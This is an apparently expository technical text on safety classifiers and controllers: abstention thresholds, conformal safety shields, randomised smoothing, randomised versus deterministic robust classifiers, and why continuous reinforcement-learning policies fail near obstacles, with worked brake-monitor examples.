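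Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this factor of two holds in general. He compared two kinds of classifier. One never abstains and labels an example correctly after any change of up to e/2. The other labels the unaltered example correctly, and after any change of up to e it either gives the correct label or abstains. Given unlimited computing time, one can build either kind from the other without adding errors on altered examples.

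A classifier that may abstain can be turned into one that never does, for examples altered by up to e/2. If the first classifier abstains on an altered example, the second searches all inputs within e/2 of it for one that the first labels, and uses that label. The search succeeds because the original example is within range. Any input it finds is at most e from the original example, so its label is correct.

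In the other direction, a classifier that never abstains can be modified to abstain whenever some input within e/2 has a different label. If someone alters an example by up to e, the midpoint between the original and the altered input is within e/2 of both, so it has the correct label. Unless the modified classifier abstains, the altered input must have the same label as the midpoint. However, the modified classifier also abstains on some unaltered examples.

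Searching all nearby inputs is not feasible for a large neural network, so the result does not lead directly to better classifiers. Tramèr uses it instead to test published claims about detectors. A detector that handles 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under changes of 8 levels implies a classifier with 90 per cent robust accuracy under changes of 4 levels. The best such classifier at the time, without additional training data, reached about 79 per cent. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Later tests broke many of these detectors.

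These definitions count abstaining on an altered input as a success. If a vehicle stops whenever its classifier abstains, an attacker could stop it at will by altering the classifier's inputs.

### Coverage and error

A classifier may also abstain because an input is ambiguous. Under C. K. Chow's rule, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention c. If the most likely class has probability p, choosing it has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when p is at least 1 − c and abstain otherwise. For example, if a blurred image comes from a cat 70 per cent of the time, answering "cat" has an average penalty of 0.3. The classifier should therefore abstain if c is 0.2 but answer if c is 0.4.

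In a brake monitor, a wrong "go" is much worse than a wrong "brake". Suppose a wrong "go" has a loss of 100, a wrong "brake" a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.5, and let q be the probability that the vehicle needs to brake. The expected loss is then 100q for "go" and 1 − q for "brake". "Go" has the lowest expected loss when q is below 0.005, "brake" when q is above 0.5, and "abstain" in between.

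Selective classification applies the same idea when nobody can state the costs. The classifier answers only when some measure of its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers the selective error rate if the classifier is usually less confident when it is wrong.

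A confidence threshold alone does not guarantee an abstention band of any particular width. If the small monitor network abstains unless one class has a probability of at least 80 per cent, it abstains between about 13 and 27 metres. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves the more likely class unchanged at every distance but shrinks the band from 14 metres to 14 centimetres. A designer who wants protection against sensor error must therefore also limit how fast the scores change.

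The networks that Hu and colleagues trained in 2026 have such a limit, and their results show what a wider band costs. Suppose their largest CIFAR-10 network answers only when it can guarantee its label within a distance d. Without abstaining, it labels 92.7 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. With abstention, the figures are:

| Guaranteed distance d | Minimum width of the band | Correct labels given | Correct labels withheld |
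|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.28 | 81.7% | 11.0% |
| 0.28 | 0.56 | 68.6% | 24.1% |
| 0.42 | 0.85 | 55.8% | 36.9% |

The network mislabels the other 7.3 per cent of images, and it would also abstain on some of these. At the smallest distance, coverage is therefore between 81.7 and 89.0 per cent, and at most 8.2 per cent of the answers are wrong. The true error rate is probably lower, but the published figures do not separate wrong answers from abstentions.

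The best network depends on how wide the band must be. Hu and colleagues also compare networks trained without computer-generated images. One of their own networks labels 85.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly, against 71.6 per cent for an older design called AOL. At a guaranteed distance of 0.42, however, AOL labels 49.0 per cent of images correctly and the newer network only 43.3 per cent.

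### Sets of possible answers

Instead of abstaining, a classifier can report a set of all plausible answers. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the correct answer with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent.

The method uses calibration examples that have known answers and were not used to train the network. For each one, it records 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a high score means a bad prediction. With 825 examples and a target of 95 per cent, the method sorts the scores and takes the 785th smallest. If that score is 0.9, the set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 0.1. When the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score for its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 826 places in the ranking. The score is therefore among the lowest 785, and the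 correct label is in the set, with a probability of at least 785/826, or just over 95 per cent.

The guarantee holds on average over all inputs. If a tenth of readings are close to the threshold, the sets could contain the correct answer for only 60 per cent of those and 99 per cent of the rest, and still meet the 95 per cent target. For a brake monitor, the readings near the threshold matter most.

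The sets are discrete outputs, so the theorem covers them too. As the distance grows, the monitor's output may jump from "brake" to "brake or go" and then to "go". A controller can tolerate each jump if it responds to "brake or go" with an action that is safe in both cases.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller built on this principle for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The researchers simulated the task with a small wheeled robot. The aircraft can be in any of five positions across the taxiway, with any of three headings, which gives 15 states. At each step it can go straight, left or right, though wind or a faulty actuator may change the result.

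A shield is a filter that blocks unsafe actions. Scarbro and colleagues first build one for an aircraft whose state is always known. For each state and action, they calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far over a short period, assuming the best possible choices after that action. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most a limit λ. When the camera leaves several states possible, the shield permits only actions it would permit in all of them.

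Sometimes no action passes this test. Suppose the set contains one state in which the aircraft is about to leave the taxiway on the left and another in which it is about to leave on the right. The first state requires a right turn and the second a left turn, so the shield blocks every action. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state. In their experiments, each of the 15 states had at least one permitted action, so the aircraft could get stuck only because it was uncertain about its state.

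The experiments covered runs of up to 30 steps, with conformal targets of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent. Higher targets produced larger sets, so the aircraft failed less often but got stuck more often. At 95 per cent, it completed more runs than an aircraft whose shield used only the network's single best estimate, but at the higher targets it completed fewer because it was very likely to get stuck. Getting stuck also accounted for part of the fall in failures, since a run that stops early has less time to fail.

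The formal guarantee is weak. For an aircraft that always knows its state and never gets stuck, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ at 0.1, the strictest limit they tested, the bound for 30 steps is about 96 per cent. λ would have to be about 0.0003 to bring the bound below 1 per cent. Scarbro and colleagues leave to future work a similar guarantee for an aircraft with imperfect perception. One difficulty is that the shield changes which states the aircraft visits, so the images it sees may no longer resemble the calibration images.

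Stuck states can also arise when perception is perfect. A shield that checks only a fixed number of steps ahead may permit an action that leads to a state where it permits no action. Earlier shields avoided this by comparing each action with the safest one available in the same state, so at least one action always passed. But the safest available action may still be very dangerous. A fixed limit on risk rules such actions out, and the system then needs a fallback.

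### What the system does after an abstention

Scarbro and colleagues suggest several responses to a stuck state, including taking another reading, going straight ahead, halting, and alerting a human operator. They do not study which is safe. Each of these is an action, and so is continuing as before while waiting for more information.

If the fallback is one of the two original actions, abstention only moves the threshold. A monitor that abstains from 18 to 22 metres and brakes whenever it abstains behaves like one with a single threshold at 22 metres. Distances of 21.9 and 22.1 metres still lead to different actions, so a small measurement error can change the action. This is harmless if both actions are safe near 22 metres, but then a plain threshold there would work just as well. Abstention helps only if the fallback is a different action or gives the system time to learn more.

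The fallback must also be safe from every point in the band. Suppose the vehicle travels at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 6 m/s², so it needs 18.75 metres to stop. Below 18 metres, the monitor's "brake" command applies full braking. The table compares four fallbacks for the band from 18 to 22 metres, ignoring reaction time. The last column covers obstacles that appear suddenly, such as a pedestrian who steps into the road and stops.

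| Fallback in the band | Result on a normal approach | Nearest sudden appearance in the band that it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | Hits the obstacle at 3 m/s | None |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | Stops 1.25 m short | 19.5 m |
| Brake gradually harder, from 0 at 22 m to 6 m/s² at 18 m | Stops 1.25 m short | 18.84 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | Stops 3.25 m short | 18.75 m |

Waiting at full speed for a clearer reading causes a collision. Constant gentle braking is safe on a normal approach but not if the obstacle first appears 19 metres away. Gradual braking is almost as safe as full braking, and the braking force does not jump at either edge of the band. The label still jumps from "go" to "abstain" at 22 metres, but a small error there hardly changes what the vehicle does.

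Lamport describes a similar solution for a driver heading towards a tree in the middle of the road. The driver can slow down continuously and stop before reaching the tree, then take as long as necessary to choose a side. In theory the choice could take forever, but the car never hits the tree.

This solution requires a safe intermediate action. There may be none at a yellow light, an example Sherman and colleagues use to show that giving no answer is sometimes unacceptable. The car's safety there depends instead on an overlap between the situations in which it can safely stop and those in which it can safely go.

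## Must a safety classifier randomise?

A car 40 metres from a yellow light can safely go or stop, so its controller could randomise the decision by tossing a coin, which gives each answer a stated probability. The nondeterministic programs that Sherman and colleagues describe have no such probabilities. One of them might choose to go at 40 metres every day for ten years and then choose to stop, depending on which approximations it receives.

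A safety proof for a randomised program can therefore allow a dangerous answer if it is rare enough, but a proof for a nondeterministic program cannot. The difference also matters because someone trying to cause an accident could choose the approximations by influencing the sensor, but could not choose the result of a random draw inside the machine.

### The input where the odds are even

Let p(x) be the probability that the brake monitor outputs "brake" at distance x. The theorem about discrete outputs does not apply to p, because a probability can take any value from 0 to 1. So p can fall continuously from 1 at 5 metres to 0 at 100 metres, but it must then equal one half at some distance in between.

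*If p is continuous on a connected space, and is above one half at one input and below one half at another, then it equals one half somewhere.*

Because p is continuous, the inputs where p is above one half form an open set, and so do the inputs where p is below one half. These sets do not overlap, and neither is empty. Since the input space is connected, they cannot cover all of it, so p must equal one half at some input.

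Suppose that exactly one answer is right at each input, and that each answer is right somewhere. Then no continuous p gives the right answer more than half the time at every input. If one did, it would be above one half wherever "brake" is right and below one half wherever "go" is right, so it would never equal one half, which is impossible for a continuous p that takes values on both sides.

For example, let "brake" be right up to 20 metres and "go" right beyond that, and let p fall steadily from 1 at 19 metres to 0 at 21:

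| Distance | Probability of "brake" | Right answer | Probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 m | 1 | brake | 1 |
| 19.6 m | 0.7 | brake | 0.7 |
| 20 m | 0.5 | brake | 0.5 |
| 20.1 m | 0.45 | go | 0.55 |
| 21 m | 0 | go | 1 |

A steeper p would make fewer distances unreliable but would not improve the worst case. No continuous p has a better worst case than a monitor that decides by tossing a fair coin, which is right half the time at every distance.

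Random sensor error has the same effect, even if the designer never intended to randomise. Suppose the monitor brakes when its distance reading is below 20 metres, and the reading's error is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. At a true distance of x metres, the monitor brakes with probability Φ((20 − x)/0.1), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This probability is continuous in x. It is 0.84 at 19.9 metres and 0.5 at 20 metres.

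An overlap region removes the difficulty. If "brake" is acceptable below 25 metres and "go" is acceptable above 15, p can fall from 1 to 0 between those distances, and the monitor is never wrong. This works for any two answers whose acceptable regions are open and together cover a metric space, provided neither answer is acceptable everywhere. Let b be the distance from x to the nearest input where "brake" is unacceptable, and g the distance to the nearest input where "go" is unacceptable. Then

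p(x) = b/(b + g)

is continuous, and it gives an unacceptable answer probability zero. At 17 metres, b is 8 and g is 2, so the monitor brakes with probability 0.8.

A fixed threshold at 20 metres would never be wrong here either. But randomising also gives nearby distances similar probabilities, so an error of 10 centimetres changes p by at most 0.01.

### Drawing the answer

The monitor can draw its answer by generating a random number u between 0 and 1 and outputting "brake" if u is below p(x). This is another threshold. The theorem applies to it because the pair (x, u) is a point in a connected strip, and the rule gives different answers in different parts of the strip. A program that compares u and p(x) exactly will never finish if they are equal, but for any given x only one value of u causes this, and the probability of drawing it is zero.

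The comparison is also fast. Suppose the program has the first k binary digits of u and knows p(x) to within 2⁻ᵏ. The chance that it still cannot determine whether u or p(x) is larger is at most 4/2ᵏ. With 40 digits, this bound is about one in 275 billion. If the program then stops and outputs "brake", its stated probabilities change by no more than that. The circuit that supplies the random digits must still settle on 0 or 1, so randomising does not avoid Buridan's Principle.

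### One draw per approach

Cameras and distance sensors produce many readings per second, and a monitor that makes a new random draw for each one will flicker between answers. If both answers are equally likely for 30 successive frames, the probability that all 30 agree is 2 × (1/2)³⁰, or about 2 in a billion. On average, the answer changes 14.5 times.

Repeated draws also make rare errors likely. If the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of outputting a wrong "go" on each frame, it has a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 300 frames.

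Making the first "brake" final would stop the flicker, but the outcome would then depend on how often the sensor takes a reading. The p that falls from 1 at 15 metres to 0 at 25 shows this for a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second. If the first draw is at 24.5 metres and the sensor takes ten readings per second, the monitor makes four draws by the time the vehicle is 20 metres away, and in 25 per cent of approaches none of them is "brake". At 30 readings per second it makes ten draws, and the figure falls to 3 per cent.

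The monitor should therefore draw u once per approach and keep it. If u is 0.3, the monitor brakes at any distance below 22 metres. On each approach it acts as an ordinary threshold monitor whose threshold was drawn at random between 15 and 25 metres. Noisy readings near 22 metres can still make the output switch back and forth, so the monitor also needs hysteresis. It needs a rule for when a new approach begins, which is another discrete decision. If several controllers act on the decision separately, they must share the draw.

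### Randomised smoothing

Engineers can also use random noise to build a classifier with a guaranteed margin. The method, randomised smoothing, starts from any ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, and has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy and count the labels.
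3. Output the label with the most votes, or abstain if the vote is too close.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand. Let p now be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label. With two classes, the winning label stays the same after any change of Euclidean size less than

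R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. That is enough to change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by more than two levels each.

In the proof, the easiest base classifier to attack, among all those with the same p, has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of size d lowers its winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.99 to about 0.63, and a change of 0.58 lowers it to one half. The same change lowers the probability no further for any other base classifier with the same p. The theorem therefore holds however the base classifier works, so engineers can apply it to very large networks.

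The radius shrinks to zero as the vote approaches a tie. With σ at 0.25:

| Probability of the winning label | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

The ideal smoothed classifier, which outputs the most probable label, is deterministic. Its vote probabilities are exact properties of the input, and they vary continuously even where the base classifier jumps. But the most probable label must still change at a tie. Smoothing does not change a threshold monitor's decisions. With a threshold of 20 metres and noise of 1 metre, a reading of 17 metres gives "brake" with probability Φ(3), and the guaranteed radius is 3 metres, the distance to the threshold. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves every two-class linear classifier unchanged.

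The program estimates vote probabilities from random samples because nobody can calculate them exactly for a large network. It abstains when a statistical test cannot rule out a tie. With 100 copies and a permitted error rate of 0.1 per cent, it returns a label if the vote is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 copies, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. But at an exact tie, the program abstains at least 99.9 per cent of the time, however many copies it uses. An attacker can therefore force abstentions by moving an image close to a tie, without changing the ideal classifier's label.

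Guaranteeing a radius takes far more copies of an image than choosing a label does. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to guarantee a radius, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. Choosing a label with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, in which a vehicle at 15 metres per second travels 2.25 metres. Even if every copy gets the same label, 100,000 copies can guarantee a radius of at most about 3.8σ, and 100 copies at most 1.5σ.

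Each guarantee also has a permitted failure rate, which was 0.1 per cent in these experiments. A system that certified 30 frames per second could therefore issue a false certificate every 33 seconds on average without violating the theorem. A designer who wants a low failure rate over a whole journey must set a much stricter limit per frame.

The program may give different answers for the same image on different runs. With 100 copies and a winning probability of 0.67, it gives the label in about half of the runs and abstains in the rest. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) recommends consistent labels for critical decisions and shows how to get them by fixing the noise samples in advance. With enough samples, the resulting deterministic classifier is likely to withstand attacks about as well as the randomised one.

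### Certified results since 2019

Cohen and colleagues certified these shares of a sample of 500 ImageNet images:

| Guaranteed radius | Noise σ | Correct with guarantee | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

At a radius of 1, the smoothed classifier's 2019 figure of 37 per cent is well above the 22.4 per cent that Hu and colleagues reported in 2026 for a network with a deterministic guarantee. However, the smoothed classifier's guarantee can fail, and it has to run the network many times per image instead of once.

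More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore chooses the noise level separately for each image. One smoothed network selects σ from a short list, and another classifies the image with that amount of noise. In relative terms, this certified 15.6 per cent more CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 than earlier methods of the same kind, and 20 per cent more at 0.75. It requires about 60 per cent more computation than ordinary smoothing.

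Selecting σ from a list is a discrete decision about a continuous input, so the selected value has to jump somewhere. Sun and colleagues prove that the label is safe only within a distance where both the label and the selected σ stay the same. An image close to a switch between two noise levels therefore gets a small guaranteed radius, even if it is far from any change of label.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures for a different measure of distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes to an image. Its method certifies 84.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 0.5 and 76.1 per cent at 3, compared with 69.8 and 29.2 per cent for the best earlier results in its comparison. A distance of 3 allows 765 levels of change in total, such as one level in each of 765 values. The method is also nearly ten times as fast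 as ordinary smoothing, because it calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network near the input. Its certificates therefore depend on how good that approximation is, unlike those from Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

Smoothing also works on data other than images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a classifier that detects intrusions in network traffic. In four tests, the certified accuracy was between 59 and 82 per cent, while the classifier withstood between 91 and 100 per cent of actual attacks. The paper attributes the difference to cautious estimates from only 200 samples. But the attacks were designed against a different model, so stronger ones might have succeeded more often. The attack figures also leave out traffic that the classifier misclassified without an attack.

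### Can a mixture beat every deterministic classifier?

Smoothing uses randomness to estimate a deterministic answer. A designer can instead leave the answer random, in the hope that an attacker who cannot predict the draw will fail more often. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one performs better. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved that for any randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic one is at least as robust. The two theorems do not contradict each other because they assume different attackers.

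In both, the attacker can move each example by up to a fixed distance and knows the classifier's probabilities but not the result of the draw. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure adversarial risk, the average probability of a wrong answer after the worst permitted move. Without an attacker, according to *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024), randomising gives no advantage in average performance on a fixed distribution of inputs. A mixture's average loss is the average of its members' losses, so at least one member does as well as the mixture.

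Randomising can help against an attacker when the classifiers have different weaknesses. Suppose the designer picks one of two classifiers at random for each input. For some inputs, the attacker can fool either classifier, but no single change fools both. The attacker then has to guess which classifier will be used, as in the game of matching pennies, and succeeds half the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the resulting advantage the matching penny gap, and prove that a mixture's risk is the average risk of its members minus the average gap.

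If both classifiers have a risk of 0.40, and 20 per cent of examples are of this kind, the mixture's risk is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. If one has a risk of 0.65 instead, the mixture's risk is 0.425, which is higher than 0.40, so the designer should use the better classifier alone. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) derives a related condition for cases where people change their behaviour to suit a published rule.

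Mixing thresholds does not improve the brake monitor. Suppose the designer mixes thresholds of 19, 20 and 21 metres, and an obstacle is at 18 metres. An attacker who wants a false "go" raises the reading as far as possible, and that one change takes it past every threshold the attacker can reach. The matching penny gap is therefore zero, and the mixture is no better than its best single threshold.

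The same idea proves the theorem for two classes. Any randomised monitor with a continuous p defines a family of deterministic monitors, one for each u between 0 and 1, which output "brake" when p(x) is above u. The randomised monitor picks one of them by drawing u at random. To cause a false "go", the attacker moves the reading to the point within reach where p is lowest. That single move fools every monitor in the family that any permitted move could fool, so knowing u in advance would not help the attacker. The randomised monitor's risk is therefore the average risk of the family, and at least one member has a risk no higher than that average. For a classifier that adds noise to its input, that member is a smoothed classifier, though the share of votes it needs to output "brake" may differ from one half.

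The deterministic replacement may need more compute. A mixture of ten networks runs one of them per input, while the replacement takes a weighted vote of all ten. The theorem also assumes that the designer is free to use the replacement, which may be more complex than the original networks.

In Pinot and colleagues' model, the attacker incurs a penalty that depends either on how many examples it changes or on how far it moves them. The penalty represents limited computing power or the risk of detection. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 for each altered example and a successful attack is worth 1. Against a deterministic classifier, the attacker attacks only where success is certain, and gains 0.7 each time. Now suppose the designer uses that classifier 80 per cent of the time and a second classifier, trained to resist those attacks, the other 20 per cent. The same attack now succeeds with probability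 0.8, so the attacker's average gain falls to 0.5. An attack aimed at the second classifier would succeed with probability 0.2, so its expected value of 0.2 would be less than the penalty.

This explains how both theorems can hold. An attacker facing a mixture is penalised for some attacks that fail, which matters only if attacks carry a penalty. Pinot and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the attacker does not randomise, and it does not quantify the improvement.

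A gradual cost to the attacker can also remove the need for a jump in the classifier's score. In *On a Class of Adversarial Classification Problems which admit a Continuous Solution*, Carlier and Sylvestre (2025) study two-class problems where the attacker's cost depends continuously on the original and altered inputs. They prove that some continuous score is optimal under mild conditions on how the classifier's errors count. A continuous optimal score may not exist when the attacker can move an example freely up to a fixed distance but no further. In either case, a system that must choose between "brake" and "go" has to turn the score into a discrete answer.

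Experiments support randomising less than early results suggested. Pinot and colleagues' mixture of two networks classified 55 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks of 8 levels, against 42 per cent for a single network trained to resist attacks. That 55 per cent may be too high, because Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, report that later studies found existing mixtures more vulnerable than their developers had claimed. Even if it is right, it is well below the 75.3 per cent of the best model in the ranking that Bunzel reviewed.

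Randomised defences are easy to overrate because a weak attack may work against only a few of the possible random choices. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a defence that resized each image at random and added a random border. Its developers' strongest attack left the network 32.8 per cent accurate on images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. The paper's attack defeated the defence by searching for changes to the image that worked on average over the random choices.

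Attackers may also be able to try again. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention work by Lucas and others on an attacker who makes several attempts and needs only one to succeed. If a classifier randomises independently on each attempt and is right 90 per cent of the time on an altered image, submitting that image ten times gives a 65 per cent chance of at least one error.

### More than two classes

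With three or more classes, randomising can lower the risk below that of every deterministic classifier, even when attacks carry no penalty. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely inputs, each of a different class, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbours to the same point, but not two inputs further apart.

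A deterministic classifier can give that shared point only one label, so it can protect at most one of each pair of neighbours. In a ring of five, it can protect at most two inputs, and the risk is 3/5. A randomised classifier can choose between the two labels with equal probability wherever neighbours conflict. It is then right at least half the time on every input, so its risk is 1/2.

Randomising has this advantage only for some patterns of conflicts, such as a ring with an odd number of inputs. With two classes, the labels around a ring must alternate, so the number of inputs is always even. A deterministic classifier can then protect every second input and match the coin's risk of 1/2.

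The advantage of randomising can be much larger than in the ring of five. Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs, each of a different class, and the attacker can move any two to a shared point but never three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one input, for a risk of 0.9, while a randomised classifier achieves a risk of 0.5. As the number of classes grows, the difference approaches 0.5.

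All these examples require inputs of different classes that an attacker can move to the same point. The CIFAR-10 training images described earlier are too far apart for an attack of the usual size to do this. Some deterministic classifier therefore has zero risk on those images, and no randomised classifier can do better. A mixture of trained networks can still help if the networks are vulnerable to different changes.

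## What must a learned controller do when it can pass an obstacle on either side?

A steering angle can take any value, so the theorem about discrete outputs does not apply to a controller that sets one. The theorem also did not apply to the brake monitor when it set a graded braking force, and every intermediate force was harmless. But a steering angle halfway between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right causes a collision.

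### The tree and the balloon

Lamport's driver, heading for a tree in the middle of the road, can stop first and then choose a side. This works because a road has width as well as length. If a row of cars right across the road all drive north by the same continuous rule, their positions at any later moment form an unbroken curve. If every car keeps its speed, the curve cannot get past the tree without touching it, so some car crashes. If the cars heading for the tree slow down and stop, the curve bends round the south side of the tree and stays unbroken. At the railway crossing, the car can only move along the road, so the curve has no room to bend.

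Two people walking towards each other face the same problem as the car approaching the tree. They will stop before they collide, but they may take arbitrarily long to get past each other.

Lamport considers an aeroplane, which cannot stop, flying north towards a stationary balloon. The pilot can pass to the east or west, above or below, or at any angle in between, so there is no discrete decision. Some starting positions must still lead to a collision. Lamport assumes that the aeroplane always reaches the vertical plane through the balloon, and that if it starts far enough to the east it passes to the east, and likewise for west, above and below.

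Aeroplanes that start on the edges of a large upright rectangle south of the balloon pass the balloon at points that form a closed loop around it. If the rectangle is gradually shrunk to a point, the loop also changes gradually and ends as a point, because the passing point depends continuously on the starting point. A loop around the balloon cannot shrink to a point without crossing the balloon, so at least one starting position inside the rectangle leads to a collision. Because the balloon takes up space, a whole region of starting positions leads to a collision.

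The theorem about discrete outputs relied on the acceptable outcomes falling into separate pieces, such as left and right of the tree. The acceptable points around the balloon form a single piece, but the hole in it is enough to cause a collision.

### When no continuous policy is safe

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, using a numerical reward for good outcomes. It produces a policy, a rule that turns the current state, such as position and speed, into an action. For continuous actions, the policy is usually a neural network whose output depends continuously on the state. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proved that for some tasks no continuous policy is safe.

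Suppose a robot may start anywhere around a pillar and must reach a charging station within a time T without touching the pillar. The theorem assumes that the action changes at a limited rate as the state changes, and that the robot's motion responds to state and action at a limited rate too. It also needs two conditions on where the robot starts and finishes:

- The starting states include a loop that cannot shrink to a point without touching the obstacle, such as a ring around the pillar.
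- Every loop in the goal region can shrink to a point without touching the obstacle. This holds for a charging station that stands to one side of the pillar.

Under these conditions, every continuous policy fails from at least one start. Suppose robots start at every point of the ring and follow the same policy. At each moment their positions form a closed loop, which moves and deforms gradually. If the policy were safe, the loop would never touch the pillar. If every robot also reached the charging station on time, the whole loop would be there at time T and could shrink to a point. The original ring could then shrink to a point without touching the pillar, which is impossible. So at least one robot hits the pillar or fails to arrive on time. Stopping behind the pillar, as Lamport's driver does, counts as failing to arrive.

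The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If a drone may start anywhere around a ball hanging in the air, any loop of starting points can be shrunk to a point without touching the ball, so the theorem does not apply. But the same argument, with a sphere of starting points in place of the ring, still rules out a continuous policy.

Zou and colleagues also cover the more common case where every start is on the same side of the obstacle. A continuous policy can then be safe, but only if it always goes left or always goes right. If the best policy goes left from some starts and right from others, no continuous policy can match it. Lamport similarly notes that a driver could avoid the decision by always passing to the right of the tree, but no driver would follow that rule if the tree stood at the right-hand edge of the road.

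### A centimetre either side of the centre

In one simulated task, Zou and colleagues placed an obstacle on the line a vehicle was supposed to follow. In another, a second vehicle approached from the left, and the controlled vehicle had to either speed up and pass first or slow down and give way. They compared their method with two standard ones that produce continuous policies.

In tests during training, one of the continuous policies earned about as much reward as the new method and seemed to meet the safety limits. The researchers then started the vehicle 1 centimetre to the left of the centre line, exactly on it, and 1 centimetre to the right. The new method's policy switched abruptly from passing the obstacle on one side to passing it on the other. The continuous policy changed its steering gradually between left and right, so near the centre it steered almost straight ahead and broke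 the safety limit.

Random testing can easily miss such a narrow band of starts. If the dangerous band is 1 centimetre wide and the road is 4 metres wide, a random start falls in the band once in 400 tries on average, so a test with 100 random starts misses it 78 per cent of the time. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers had not noticed the problem.

They also tested a warehouse robot, a Geekplus M200, which drove at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With a continuous policy, it avoided the obstacle when it started to the left or right of centre but hit it when it started in the centre. With the new policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried. In all these experiments, the robot or vehicle started on the same side of the obstacle, so a continuous policy that always went left could have been safe. The continuous policy they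 tested on the robot failed because it went left from some starts and right from others.

The remedy is to let the action jump between left and right. The network proposes several candidate actions and weights each one, and the controller carries out the one with the largest weight. Suppose the candidates are to steer 0.3 radians left or 0.3 radians right. A centimetre left of centre, the weights might be 0.51 for left and 0.49 for right, and a centimetre right of centre they might be reversed. The controller would then steer the full 0.3 radians left in the first case and right in the second. A weighted average of the candidates would steer it only 0.006 radians to that side, which is practically straight ahead.

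As in an image classifier, the jump comes only from choosing the largest value. During training, Zou and colleagues limit how fast each candidate can change with the state. Otherwise a single candidate might approximate the jump with a very steep slope, which would narrow the dangerous band but not remove it.

The risk that the circuit fails to settle on a side in time is negligible, as an earlier section showed. Sensor noise is a much larger problem.

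### Noise at the dividing line

A policy that switches direction at the centre line chooses a side again at every reading, and each choice can reverse the last. De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, demonstrated this with a simulated vehicle that moves forward at a speed of 1 and has five possible sideways speeds from −1 to 1. They trained it with DQN, a standard method that scores each possible action and takes the highest-scoring one. The resulting policy steered the vehicle past the obstacle on whichever side of the centre line it was already on.

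The researchers then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the sideways position reading. Vehicles that started 0.15 to the left or right of centre got past the obstacle, but the vehicle that started at the centre crashed. A vehicle slightly left of centre may get a reading slightly right of centre and steer right. Once it has crossed the centre line, the opposite error can send it back. If this continues until the vehicle is too close to turn away, it hits the obstacle. De Priester and colleagues point out that arbitrarily small noise can cause such a crash.

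Their other example has no obstacle. A point on a circle must move to a target at angle 0, in either direction, like a robot turning to face north. No continuous policy can bring it there from every start. The point has to move clockwise when it is just to one side of the target and anticlockwise when it is just to the other. The velocity therefore changes sign along the rest of the circle, so by the intermediate value theorem it is zero at some angle other than the target, and a point that starts there never moves.

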